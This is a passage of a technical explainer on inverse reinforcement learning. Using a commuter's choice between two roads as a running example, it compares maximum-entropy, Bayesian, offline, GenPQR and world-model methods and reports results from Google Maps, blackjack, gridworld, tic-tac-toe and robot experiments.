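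The observer fits the weights by repeatedly solving the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computing the feature totals of the resulting policy, and moving each weight in proportion to the demonstrator's total minus the policy's. The problem is convex, so this cannot get stuck at a suboptimal solution. If both weights start at zero, the policy splits evenly between the roads. The driver takes the short road more often and so meets more jams (0.225 against 0.15), and the first update therefore raises the reward for jams. The procedure ends at L = −0.30 and c = 1.01, the same values the Gaussian prior gave. These weights reproduce the driver's behaviour exactly, but maximum entropy determines only the policy, and several sets of weights can produce the same policy.

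Soft Q-values also differ from the ordinary Q-values in Ramachandran and Amir's formula when there are several decisions. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share a first stretch. Ordinary Q-values are equal at the first fork, so the separate route gets probability 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Rawat and Rust call this label bias. Soft Q-values add ln 2 to the branch with two routes, which gives each route 1/3. That makes sense if the two routes are real alternatives, but less sense if they differ only in which side of a traffic island they pass.

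Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2010 method on a simulated helicopter that was meant to hover. The demonstrations were five 100-step flights in which random errors disturbed an optimal controller. A margin method performed poorly because no cost function had an optimal flight that matched the flawed demonstrations. The optimal controller for the costs inferred by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true costs, and often better. This improvement is guaranteed there because the costs are quadratic and the dynamics linear, so the soft policy is the optimal controller plus random noise, and removing the noise lowers any quadratic cost. There is no similar guarantee in the driver's case.

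### The same formula in economics

Economists had reached the soft Bellman equation before the entropy argument. In the dynamic discrete choice models that grew out of Rust's work on bus engines, the randomness comes from hidden payoffs, such as the errand along the long road. With Gumbel payoffs of scale σ, the average value of the best action, hidden payoff included, is

V(s) = σ ln Σ exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

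With σ = 1, this is the second line of the soft Bellman equation, so the Q-values and choice probabilities are also identical in every state and for any number of decisions.

Rawat and Rust show where the two accounts differ. In IRL, the agent maximises reward plus σ times the entropy of its policy, as though it liked mixing its actions. In economics, the same entropy term is the average hidden payoff of the actions the agent chooses. At L = 3 and c = 2, the driver's average cost is 1.175 and the soft value at the fork is −0.61. The gap of 0.56 between −1.175 and −0.61 is the entropy of the 75/25 split. In the economic account, the hidden payoff averages −ln 0.25 = 1.39 on mornings when the driver takes the long road and −ln 0.75 = 0.29 on mornings when the driver takes the short one. With this payoff included, both kinds of morning are worth −0.61 on average.

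An observer could not distinguish the accounts from any record of trips on these two roads, but must still choose between them to improve on the driver. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policies. They mention a third interpretation, that entropy represents the cost of finding out which option is best, but those who proposed it worked it out only for a single decision.

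The equivalence lets each field use the other's methods. Fitting a maximum-entropy model is the same as finding the rewards that make the observed actions most probable, which economists were already doing. Both fields faced the heavy computation of solving the Bellman equation again for every trial reward. A method from economics, due to Hotz and Miller (1993), avoids this when the reward is linear in known features. The observer first estimates the demonstrator's choice probabilities directly, as in cloning, then uses the known dynamics to compute, only once, the feature totals that would follow each action if the demonstrator kept choosing in the same way. Comparing these totals with the observed choices gives the reward's weights on the features. Errors in the first estimate carry over into the weights, but repeating the procedure with updated probabilities can recover the lost precision.

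### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL combines several of these methods. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* trains a reward function with 360 million parameters on a road network of 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, with features such as its length, surface, speed limit and predicted travel time. The training data consist of about 110 million trips from two weeks of anonymised navigation data.

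At this scale, the reward function has a practical advantage over a clone because one set of rewards works for every destination, while a clone needs a different policy for each. Google can compute the reward for each segment in advance and then use an ordinary route-finding program to find the routes.

The paper introduces Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which saves computing time by using a softmax policy for only the first H decisions and assuming the single best route after that. RHIP reduces to a margin method when H = 0, to the Bayesian model when H = 1, and to maximum entropy when H is unlimited. H = 10 worked best and also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The paper suggests that people may weigh their nearby options in detail and approximate the rest of the journey.

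Accuracy here means that the recommended route matches the traveller's actual route exactly. For driving worldwide, this rose from 42.8% of trips with hand-tuned costs to 49.6% with RHIP, the relative improvement of about 16% in the paper's headline. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a set of test cities, because worldwide data were not available for them. In the same cities, hand-tuned costs matched 42.7% of car trips, and the inferred rewards did as follows:

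| Method | Linear reward | Neural network plus a term for each road segment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| RHIP | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward function adds four to five percentage points in every row. The methods that allow for noisy choices beat the margin method by about three points but hardly differ from one another. The paper reports that RHIP beats the next-best IRL method by 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers, and calls these gains significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.122).

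These figures measure agreement with travellers and do not show that people preferred the new routes. The travellers were using navigation at the time, so the app may have suggested some of the routes they took.

The application's model is also deterministic, so it does not represent chance. It gives a road that jams on 30% of mornings a single predicted travel time, so a traveller who avoids the road because it is unreliable appears to dislike it for some other reason. Errors in the map can also be mistaken for preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes. Travellers kept using the road, and the fitted model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled out the mistaken penalty.

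## Inferring a reward without modelling the environment

An observer who does not know how often the short road jams still has a record of what happened on each trip. Suppose that over 40 mornings the driver took the long road 10 times and the short road 30 times, meeting a jam on 9 of those 30. These figures already contain the 30% jam rate that the previous section took as given. Tossou and Dimitrakakis built two algorithms that use such a record directly, without separately estimating the dynamics. The reward-prior algorithm infers a reward function, while the policy-optimality algorithm infers only Q-values.

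### From reward weights to Q-values

The reward-prior algorithm starts from the Bayesian model of Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis and assumes that both the reward and the Q-value are weighted sums of known features:

ρ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · w

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · θ

The observer wants the reward weights w, but the softmax choice rule needs Q-values, so the algorithm has to turn w into θ. With known dynamics, Bellman's equation would do this. Tossou and Dimitrakakis instead use least-squares temporal differences (LSTDQ), a standard way of evaluating a policy from logged data. At each recorded step, the Q-value should equal the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next recorded state and action. A single step rarely satisfies this, because the next state is partly luck, but the errors should average out. LSTDQ chooses θ so that the errors, multiplied by each value feature in turn, sum to zero over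 the record:

Σ ψ(s, a) [ρ(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)] = 0

Substituting the weighted sums and rearranging gives θ = Cw, where C = A⁻¹Z and

A = Σ ψ(s, a) [ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, a′)]ᵀ

Z = Σ ψ(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ

The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a matrix. Neither A nor Z depends on the reward, so the observer computes C only once. After that, trying a new reward takes one matrix multiplication, whereas the methods of the previous section mostly had to solve Bellman's equation again.

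For the driver, suppose that each state and action has its own value feature and γ = 1. The LSTDQ condition for the short road is then

30 Q(short) = 9 Q(jam) + 21 Q(clear)

Since Q(jam) = −L and Q(clear) = 0, this gives Q(short) = −0.3L, as before. The jam rate enters as 9/30, though the observer never estimates it separately. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019), in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove in general that with one feature per state and action, temporal differences give exactly the same answer as counting transitions and then solving Bellman's equation. The method is more useful in large problems, where a table of transition probabilities would be impractical but a few dozen features may be enough. Using fewer features introduces an approximation error, which can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible with those features, or ten times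 for γ = 0.9.

The observer then chooses w to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by maximising

Σ {βψ(s, a) · Cw − ln Σ exp[βψ(s, a′) · Cw]}

This function is concave, so a simple hill-climbing method cannot get stuck below the maximum. β can be any positive number, since doubling it and halving w has no effect. Tossou and Dimitrakakis also tried priors that penalise overfitting and favour sparse rewards, but these priors made the optimisation harder and did not improve the results.

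A concave function can have more than one maximum. In the driver's case, with β = 1, every pair of costs on the line c − 0.3L = 1.10 fits the recorded choices equally well, and no other pair fits them better. Taking the short road every day is best for all of these pairs on the present commute, but the best choice can differ between them if the roads change. If roadworks raised the jam rate to 60%, a driver with L = 3 and c = 2 should stay on the short road (an expected cost of 1.8 against 2), while one with L = 4 and c = 2.30 should switch (2.4 against 2.3).

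### The demonstrator's policy is not the best policy

In Tossou and Dimitrakakis's method, LSTDQ uses the action that the demonstrator took next, so it gives the value of continuing to act as the demonstrator does, mistakes included. They label this result the optimal Q-value. The two values are the same for a single choice of road, but they can differ when one decision leads to another.

Suppose the driver first chooses between driving and taking a train, and picks each half the time. With β = 1, an even split means the two options have equal Q-values, so the cost of the train must equal the cost of driving. With L = 3 and c = 2, LSTDQ estimates the cost of driving as 1.175, the average over the driver's own 75/25 split between the roads. If the driver expects to choose the better road every time, the correct cost is 0.9. If the driver expects to discover hidden reasons at the fork and act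 on them, it is 0.61, the soft value from the previous section. In that last case, the observer would overstate the cost of the train by almost a factor of two.

Economists can correct this without giving up LSTDQ. Adusumilli and Eckardt use the same matrix calculation for the reward features and add a second term, G, for the hidden payoffs that the demonstrator will collect later. Leaving out a constant that does not affect choices,

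G(s, a) = γ E[−ln π(a′ | s′) + G(s′, a′)]

G has the same recursive form as a Q-value, with −ln π in place of the reward, so the observer can estimate it by temporal differences after estimating the choice probabilities. For the driver, G at the decision to drive is 0.56, which is the gap between LSTDQ's −1.175 and the soft value of −0.61. Evaluating the demonstrator's own policy is therefore enough, provided that the softmax rule comes from hidden payoffs and the observer includes G, which the reward-prior algorithm omits.

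In the 2025 version of *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Adusumilli and Eckardt tested the approach on simulated firms deciding whether to enter a market, with five continuous state variables and seven unknown parameters. Estimators that first divide the states into cells had ten times the average squared error.

### Fitting Q-values directly

The policy-optimality algorithm simplifies an earlier model by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. That model first inferred the demonstrator's policy and then considered every reward function for which the policy was within ε of optimal, with larger values of ε less probable. Searching through all such rewards is difficult, and it requires the dynamics. Tossou and Dimitrakakis skip the search by letting one set of weights determine both the policy and the Q-values. The function to maximise is the same as before, with θ in place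 of Cw:

Σ {βψ(s, a) · θ − ln Σ exp[βψ(s, a′) · θ]}

This is multinomial logistic regression of actions on features, so the algorithm is behavioural cloning with a linear softmax policy and a different interpretation of the scores. It never uses the next state. For the driver, it estimates that the short road is worth 1.10 more than the long one, but it gives no information about jams.

The observer also can't easily work back from these Q-values to a reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) explains that action probabilities determine Q-values only up to an additive constant in each state. Adding 5 to the Q-values of both roads leaves the 75/25 split unchanged but changes the apparent value of reaching the fork, and so the apparent reward of whatever led there. Only Bellman's equation links the constants in different states, and the policy-optimality algorithm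 doesn't use it.

C therefore constrains the Q-values to those that some reward in the chosen class could produce, given what followed each action in the record. If C were square and invertible, it would exclude no Q-values, and the two algorithms would fit the same policy. In the blackjack test described below, the policy-optimality algorithm has 28 free weights and the reward-prior algorithm has 14. In the gridworld, they have 320 and 64 respectively.

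Both algorithms assign the highest fitted probability to the action with the highest fitted Q-value. An observer who chooses that action therefore does what the demonstrator seems most likely to do, which, as with cloning, is not always best. An observer with a reward function can plan a new policy, but this requires either the dynamics or a method that learns from the logged transitions.

### Blackjack, a gridworld and tic-tac-toe

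Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared their algorithms with several methods that were given the true dynamics. These included maximum causal entropy, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's Bayesian method, margin methods, and FIRL, which builds reward features by combining simpler ones. They scored each method by how much less expected reward its policy earned than the optimal policy, averaged over starting states. In each test, they varied the number of demonstrations from 10 to 10,000.

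Blackjack has 201 states, defined by the player's total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player holds an ace that can count as 11. The 14 reward features were these variables, their squares and products, and a constant. Over 200 runs, the reward-prior algorithm had a lower loss than FIRL, its closest rival, and both new algorithms needed much less computing time than the others. Three of the rivals, including Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's Bayesian method, learned to always ask for another card, even after 10,000 games. Maximum entropy did better than those three but did not improve with more data.

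In the gridworld, an agent moved around a 32 by 32 grid for eight steps at a time. Each move had a 0.3 probability of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. Two corner regions gave positive rewards and the rest of the grid gave negative ones. With few demonstrations, the policy-optimality algorithm did slightly better than every other method, including FIRL. With more data, neither algorithm beat FIRL, which suits a problem with 64 features, though both came close. This test had only 10 runs.

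The demonstrators in these two tests were optimal, so no algorithm could outperform them. Using optimal demonstrators also hides the problem with LSTDQ, because the demonstrator's policy is already the best one. The tests show that an observer can recover a good policy from a log without being told the dynamics, but they cannot show that either algorithm improves on a flawed demonstrator.

In a tic-tac-toe experiment, the demonstrator was a minimax player, which assumes its opponent will play perfectly, and it chose at random among the moves that were optimal on that assumption. Its opponent in the recorded games moved at random. A minimax player never loses, but it can miss chances to beat a weak opponent because it treats all moves that secure a draw against perfect play as equally good. Over 200 runs, both algorithms learned policies that did better than the demonstrator against a random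 opponent and never lost to an optimal one. Maximum entropy only matched the demonstrator, and FIRL failed altogether.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis attribute the improvement to having allowed for a suboptimal demonstrator, whose true reward the algorithms could then pursue. This can't be the whole explanation, because the policy-optimality algorithm improved too, and it infers no reward and ignores how the opponent replied. A likelier source is the features, which describe such things as lines with two marks and empty squares where lines cross. If moves of a certain kind are minimax-optimal in many positions, they get a high score everywhere, and that score then settles choices that the demonstrator made at random. Such tie-breaking happens to help against a random opponent, but the result depends on well-chosen features. The value features also describe the board after the player's own move,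 so the observer has to know the rules of the game, and only the opponent is unknown. (Opponents who adapt raise further problems, which a later section discusses.)

Algorithms that lacked the dynamics beat methods that had them, which is also surprising. Tossou and Dimitrakakis suggest the algorithms did better because their objective has no local maxima below the global one. But the maximum entropy objective has none either, so the form of the reward and the demonstrator model probably matter as well.

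### Methods that had to act in the environment

Other researchers avoided a model of the environment by collecting new data from it. Relative entropy IRL (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) runs a randomised policy in the real environment and reweights the resulting trajectories to estimate how changing the reward would change behaviour. SCIRL (2012) is closer to logistic regression. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it treats actions as labels and Q-values as classifier scores, and uses the same weights for the reward and the Q-values. But SCIRL needs the dynamics to compute feature totals, so its successor, CSI, estimates the dynamics by regression.

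Adversarial IRL (2017) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning policy. It then updates the policy to make its transitions look more like the demonstrator's, and repeats both steps until the classifier can do no better than guess. Each round needs new transitions from the current policy, so the learner must be able to act in the environment, which rules out the method for an observer who has only a commuter's travel log.

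Kang shows that if training fully succeeds in a deterministic environment, the classifier's score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities, which is the same information cloning gives. Adversarial IRL tries to split this score into a reward and a correction for future value. Kang finds the split reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics are deterministic and connect the states in a suitable way, and training reaches an exact balance. Where chance affects what follows each action, the split can again be ambiguous.

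### One classification and a few regressions

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) drops the contest and splits the problem into parts that standard tools can handle. Its method, GenPQR, assumes the softmax rule with soft Q-values and β = 1, and uses only logged transitions.

Its starting point is that ln π(a | s), the logarithm of the demonstrator's own action probabilities, is already a reward function that explains the behaviour. If the driver received −0.29 (ln 0.75) for choosing the short road, −1.39 (ln 0.25) for the long road and nothing afterwards, the softmax rule would give exactly a 75/25 split. This reward attaches no cost to jams, so it is a poor description of the driver. But every other reward that fits the behaviour differs from it only by an amount that depends on the state, minus the discounted average of that amount in the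 next state. To pick one, the observer has to add a normalisation, which fixes the average reward of a chosen reference policy μ at a known value k(s) in each state. Often μ always takes one action, such as doing nothing, and k is zero. (Whether such a choice is justified is a question for the section on why many rewards fit the same behaviour.)

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate π with any classifier that outputs probabilities.
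2. Solve Q(s, a) = ln π(a | s) − k(s) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ follows μ.
3. Compute r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ μ(a′ | s) Q(s, a′) + k(s).

The equation in step 2 is linear and has exactly one bounded solution if γ is below 1. To solve it from data, the observer starts with Q = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regression to the results, and repeats with the new Q. The regression averages over the observed next states, so the observer does not need the transition probabilities.

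In the driver example, the reference action at the fork is the short road, with a reward of zero. The other states offer no choice, so the normalisation must specify their rewards directly. A jam has a reward of −3 and the rest have zero. The cost of the long road is counted when the driver chooses it. The trip ends after a few steps, so γ can safely be 1. Step 2 gives Q(jam) = 3. On the short road, the regression averages a 3 on jammed mornings and a 0 on clear ones, so Q(short) = ln 0.75 + 0.9 = 0.61. For the long road, the value is Q(long) = ln 0.25 = −1.39. Step 3 then gives the long road a reward of −1.39 − 0.61 = −2.00. An observer who had set the cost of a jam at 4 would have got a cost of 2.30 for the long road. The point that the method finds on the ridge therefore depends on the normalisation.

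### Comparing policies without a reward

The paper also proves that comparing any two policies needs no normalisation if the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, because the difference in their values is the same for every reward that fits the behaviour, including ln π. With ln π as the reward, always taking the short road scores −0.29 per trip and the driver's own split scores −0.56. The difference is 0.27, the same gain as before, and the observer has found it without knowing L or c. An observer who wants a better policy for the same task can therefore clone the demonstrator and then look for the policy with the highest total of ln π.

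Planning with ln π as the reward can lead to a different choice from copying the demonstrator's most frequent action. Suppose that one road leads straight to work at a cost of 1, and another leads to a second fork with two routes that cost 1.5 each. A demonstrator who values having options takes the road to the second fork 55% of the time, because the two routes together have a soft value of −1.5 + ln 2, or −0.81. An observer who copied the most frequent action, or chose the action with the highest Q-value from logistic regression, would go that way and incur a cost of 1.5. An observer who planned with ln π would add up the logarithms of the action probabilities, getting −0.60 − 0.69 = −1.29 for that way and −0.79 for the direct road, and would take the direct road. The difference of 0.5 is exactly the true difference in cost.

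As before, the advice is an improvement only if the variation in the demonstrator's behaviour is error. Adapting to a change in the dynamics, such as a higher jam rate, still requires a full reward.

### How large the errors can be

GenPQR's error bound for the recovered reward has one term for each stage of estimation:

reward error ≤ √M × {Q error + [1 + γ√K / (1 − γ)] × error in ln π}

All errors are root-mean-square averages over the demonstrator's states and actions. M is the largest ratio between the reference policy's probability of an action and the demonstrator's. For the driver, M is 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 if the reference action is the short road and 4 if it is the long road, so a common action makes a better reference. K measures how well the record covers the states that the reference policy would visit. With γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies an error in the estimated log-probabilities by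 ten even when coverage is perfect (K = 1).

With typical regression methods, the part of the error due to limited data shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many transitions. The policy term also grows with 1/√p, where p is the smallest probability of any action. If the demonstrator takes some action only 1% of the time, this factor is 10. A nearly perfect demonstrator rarely takes bad actions, so its reward is the hardest to learn. For an action that the demonstrator never takes, ln π is minus infinity, so GenPQR would need some adjustment to handle the optimal blackjack player. GenPQR's own experiments kept all estimated probabilities above about 1%.

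Evaluating a reference policy on another policy's data can also make the value estimates diverge. Kang gives an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and the only feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If 99% of the data come from state 1 and γ = 0.99, temporal-difference updates push the estimates away from zero without limit. Repeated regression also fails, because each round multiplies any error by about 1.94. GenPQR's bound accounts for this through its coverage constants and a term for what the regression cannot represent, neither of which shrinks with more data. Tossou and Dimitrakakis's use of LSTDQ is safer because it evaluates the policy that produced the data.

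### How well the reward recovery works

The experiments used an artificial environment with five-dimensional states, five actions and γ = 0.9, and a demonstrator who followed the assumed softmax rule exactly. With 1,000 training trajectories and 100 repetitions, the recovered rewards compared with the true ones as follows:

| Method | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GenPQR, cloned policy, neural network | 0.37 | 0.81 |
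| GenPQR, policy from adversarial IRL, neural network | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR, cloned policy, boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Maximum entropy | 1.17 | 0.35 |
| Reward from adversarial IRL | 2.17 | −0.01 |
| ln π used as the reward | 3.40 | 0.37 |

The fairest comparison for GenPQR is with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that it generalises. DeepPQR learns part of its solution only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the reference action, while GenPQR uses all transitions. GenPQR's advantage was largest when such transitions were scarce. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, GenPQR's error was 0.91 and DeepPQR's was 2.60. With 40 actions to choose from, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. The adversarial method was at a severe disadvantage because its reward could depend only on the state, while the true reward also depended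 on the action. Plain cloning was a better first step than adversarial training and took about a fifth of the time. The choice of regression method also mattered a great deal, since GenPQR did worse than DeepPQR when it used boosted trees.

A further test replaced the reference action with a second set of trajectories, which the observer had in addition to the behavioural record. These trajectories showed states and noisy rewards but no actions. They are enough to estimate the average reward in each state under the demonstrator's policy, which can serve as the normalisation. With 20 actions and 5,000 such trajectories, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 using a reference action. With only 100 trajectories, the error did not improve.

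The transitions in all these experiments were deterministic, apart from random restarts at the edges. The theory covers stochastic transitions, but the results do not show how well the method works with them.

Chance biases methods that solve Bellman's equation in one step by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. On any morning the observer sees only one outcome, jammed or clear. Squaring the error for single outcomes adds the variance of the next state's value, so the fit favours Q-values under which jams hardly matter. With L = 3 the extra term is 0.3 × 0.7 × 9 = 1.89, and more data do not remove it. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, train a second function to estimate this variance and subtract it. Their method fits the choices and Bellman's equation together, without a transition model, and its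 statistical error also shrinks with 1/√n. On simulated versions of Rust's bus-engine problem, it matched or outperformed the alternatives. GenPQR's repeated regressions avoid the bias because they hold the next state's value fixed while fitting the current one.

An adviser would also want to know how far to trust an estimated gain. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) builds on the same use of ln π to derive confidence intervals for a policy's value, including the value the demonstrator would achieve if some actions were no longer available. The intervals account for errors in the estimated policy and transitions. They assume that the softmax rule is correct, so the observer cannot use them to detect that it is wrong.

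Tests with people are rare. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, trained a tutoring policy on a small set of logged student decisions, without trial and error, then tested it in a class using a probability tutor. Students chose how to work on each problem, and the policy overrode a choice only when its own differed. They scored significantly higher on the final test than students whose tutor chose among the same options without adapting to the student. After adjustment for earlier scores, they also did better than students whose tutor used a reinforcement-learning policy trained on far more data, and their tutor overrode them less than half as often. The trial measured success by test scores rather than by an inferred reward, so it shows that a policy learned from a log can help people, but not that the method correctly identified what the original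 students wanted.

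## Estimating the environment and the demonstrator's beliefs about it

The methods of the previous section work without a model of the environment. But an observer who wants to advise the driver about roadworks, or about a route the driver seldom takes, must estimate the dynamics to predict outcomes that are rare or absent in the log. The simplest approach is to estimate the dynamics from the log and then run a known-dynamics method as if the estimate were exact.

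### Counting outcomes in the log

In the 40-morning record, the driver took the short road 30 times and met 9 jams, so the estimated jam rate is 0.3, with a standard error of about 0.08. As the first section showed, an error in this rate carries over into the inferred costs. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for an optimal expert. For every reward function that fits the true problem, some reward function that fits the estimated problem differs from it by at most

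|r − r̂| ≤ A(s, a) |π − π̂| + Σ V(s′) |p − p̂|

Hats mark estimates. A is how much worse an action is than the expert's own, and V is the value of the next state. The effect of an error in the dynamics is therefore proportional to how much the values of the possible next states differ. For the driver, an error of 0.1 in the jam rate times a jam penalty of 4 gives an error of 0.4 in c.

More trips on the short road reduce this error, but they provide no data about a road the driver avoids. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) points out that demonstrations show only desired behaviour in desired states. An observer who hopes to improve on the demonstrator may therefore need to recommend the actions for which the log has the least data.

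Suppose the driver could also take a ferry, which costs nothing on days when it runs and 10 on days when it doesn't. In 100 trips, the driver takes the short road 74 times, the long road 25 times and the ferry once, on a day when it runs. Counting gives the ferry a failure rate of zero. But under the softmax choice rule with β = 1, these choices imply that the ferry's Q-value is ln 74 = 4.30 below the short road's, which means an expected cost of about 5.5. An observer who trusts the count has to conclude that the driver dislikes taking the ferry as much as a cost of 5.5. A driver who doesn't mind ferries but expects this one to fail on 55% of days would make the same choices.

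### Using choices as evidence about the dynamics

Herman and colleagues avoid fixing the dynamics first. They estimate the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics and the real dynamics together, by maximising the product over the record of

π(a | s; reward, believed dynamics) × p(s′ | s, a; real dynamics)

If the demonstrator's beliefs are correct, the same probabilities appear in both factors, so every choice is evidence about the environment. Suppose the observer knows that L = 4 and c = 2.30. In the 40-morning record, the 30 short-road outcomes give an estimate of the jam rate with a standard error of 0.084. The 40 choices alone give one almost as precise, with a standard error of 0.091, because how often the demonstrator takes the short road depends on the jam rate. Combining the two reduces the standard error to 0.062.

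The driver's choices matter more for the ferry, which has only one recorded outcome. An observer who knows the cost of a failed crossing, and that the driver doesn't mind ferries, can infer a failure rate of about 55% from the driver's avoidance, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Without that knowledge, the choices determine only the total expected cost of 5.5. In larger problems, the same reward features and transition parameters apply in many states, so evidence from well-covered states can help with estimates for states with less data.

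The algorithm starts from simple counts and solves the soft Bellman equation. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter every Q-value, adjusts all the parameters, and repeats. In tests on an artificial decision problem and a transfer task, joint estimation needed less data and gave more accurate rewards and transition models.

This approach has a weakness when the demonstrator is wrong about the environment. The 55% is the driver's estimate. If the ferry really fails on only 5% of days, its expected cost is 0.5, the best of the three options. The driver takes the ferry too rarely to find this out, and an observer who assumes that the driver's beliefs are correct will also overestimate how often it fails.

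### Staying close to the data

Rawat and Rust warn that models fitted to limited data can compound the errors in an inferred reward. An observer who can't collect more data can guard against this by subtracting a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions. For example, let the penalty be 4/√n, where n is the number of times the log contains the action. After one successful crossing, simple counting puts the ferry's cost at zero if the observer doesn't allow for a dislike of ferries. The penalty raises this to 4, while the short road rises from 1.2 to about 1.66, so the observer recommends the short road. (A later section discusses why planning tends to exploit errors in a model.)

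In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) obtain cautious behaviour another way, by estimating the reward together with the expert's own model of the dynamics. Their prior expresses how accurate they think that model is, and when they assume it is very accurate, the resulting policy is robust. Their algorithms outperformed other offline IRL methods on simulated robots.

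A likely reason is that many transition models fit equally well where data are scarce, and the expert's choices are better explained by models in which the actions the expert avoided would have turned out badly. A policy planned in such a model stays close to what the expert did.

Both kinds of caution protect the driver from a recommendation based on one lucky crossing. They also prevent the observer from learning that a ferry is reliable, because that takes more crossings.

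### Exploring where the uncertainty matters

Lindner and colleagues study an observer that can act in the environment and see which action the expert would take in each state the observer reaches. Their algorithm, AceIRL, looks for informative places to explore. In their illustration, an expert recommends one of four paths, each leading to a different object. The observer can tell from the recommendation which path the expert prefers, but has to follow the paths to learn that the object the expert wants is a carrot.

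AceIRL works with the feasible reward set, which here means all reward functions that make the expert's policy optimal. For each state, action and time step, it keeps an uncertainty estimate that shrinks roughly with one over the square root of the number of visits. The simple version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a policy to collect as much of it as possible, so it seeks out poorly known parts of the environment even when they are several steps away.

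The full version of AceIRL predicts how much each possible exploration policy would reduce the uncertainty, and ignores policies that are clearly bad under the current reward estimate, since knowing exactly how bad they are is of little use. It stops once every reward that fits the true problem has a close counterpart among the recovered ones, and vice versa. Two rewards are close if acting on one instead of the other loses at most ε. In simulations, AceIRL significantly outperformed simpler exploration methods.

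In a task with H steps, S states, A actions and rewards of at most R, the number of samples it needs is at most of the order of

H⁵ R² S A / ε²

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows how the number of samples grows but not how many are needed. Halving the permitted loss takes four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task takes 32 times as many. Earlier work by Metelli and colleagues (2021) assumed a generative model, which lets the observer sample the outcome of any action in any state. Lindner and colleagues match the worst-case bound for uniform sampling with such a model, although their observer has to travel to each state from a fixed starting point. Their second bound can be lower when the best action is much better than the next best, because the observer can then identify it sooner.

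These guarantees assume finitely many states and actions and an expert who is optimal in the real environment. They don't apply to an observer who has only a fixed log, or to a driver who takes a worse road on a quarter of trips.

### Learning a world model on a robot

A robot that sees through a camera can't count visits to states, because it almost never receives the same image twice. It can instead train a world model, a network that predicts what will follow an action. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) do this while inferring a reward. Their method, MPAIL2, receives recordings of the demonstrator's sensor or camera observations, but no actions or rewards.

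The robot learns its world model from its own movements. It compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how its actions change them. As in adversarial IRL, the robot trains a reward function to score the demonstrator's transitions above its own. To choose an action, it simulates many short plans in the world model, scores them with the inferred reward and an estimate of the value beyond the plan's end, and carries out the start of a good one. It adds the outcome to its training data, so each attempt provides data on the actions it is now considering, which a fixed log could not do.

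The researchers trained robots from scratch in 96 real-world runs. The table gives average success rates over three runs per task. Where there are two figures, the first is for the best saved version of the robot's networks and the second for the last version.

| Method | Push a block | Pick and place | Put a mug on a plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 100% / 62% | 82% / 68% | 55% / 35% |
| MPAIL2 without planning | 64% / 34% | 16% / 16% | 4% / 2% |
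| Behavioural cloning | 94% | 12% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning given rewards and demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot learned to pick and place in under 40 minutes. A version without planning or a world model never succeeded at any of these tasks, so the inferred reward alone was not enough. The gap between the two figures for MPAIL2 shows that training was still unstable. The researchers needed success labels to identify the best version. Someone without those labels would have to use the last version, which did worse than cloning at pushing a block.

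A world model should also help with new tasks in the same environment, because it doesn't depend on the reward. When the robot had already learned to pick and place in one direction, its best version succeeded 94% of the time in a new direction, compared with 53% for a robot trained from scratch. Much of the benefit had disappeared by the end of training, when the last versions scored 47% and 43%.

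Han and colleagues assume an optimal expert and judge the robot by whether it completes the demonstrated task. They show that a robot can learn a useful model and reward together, but they don't test whether it could correct a demonstrator's mistakes.

### When the demonstrator is wrong about the odds

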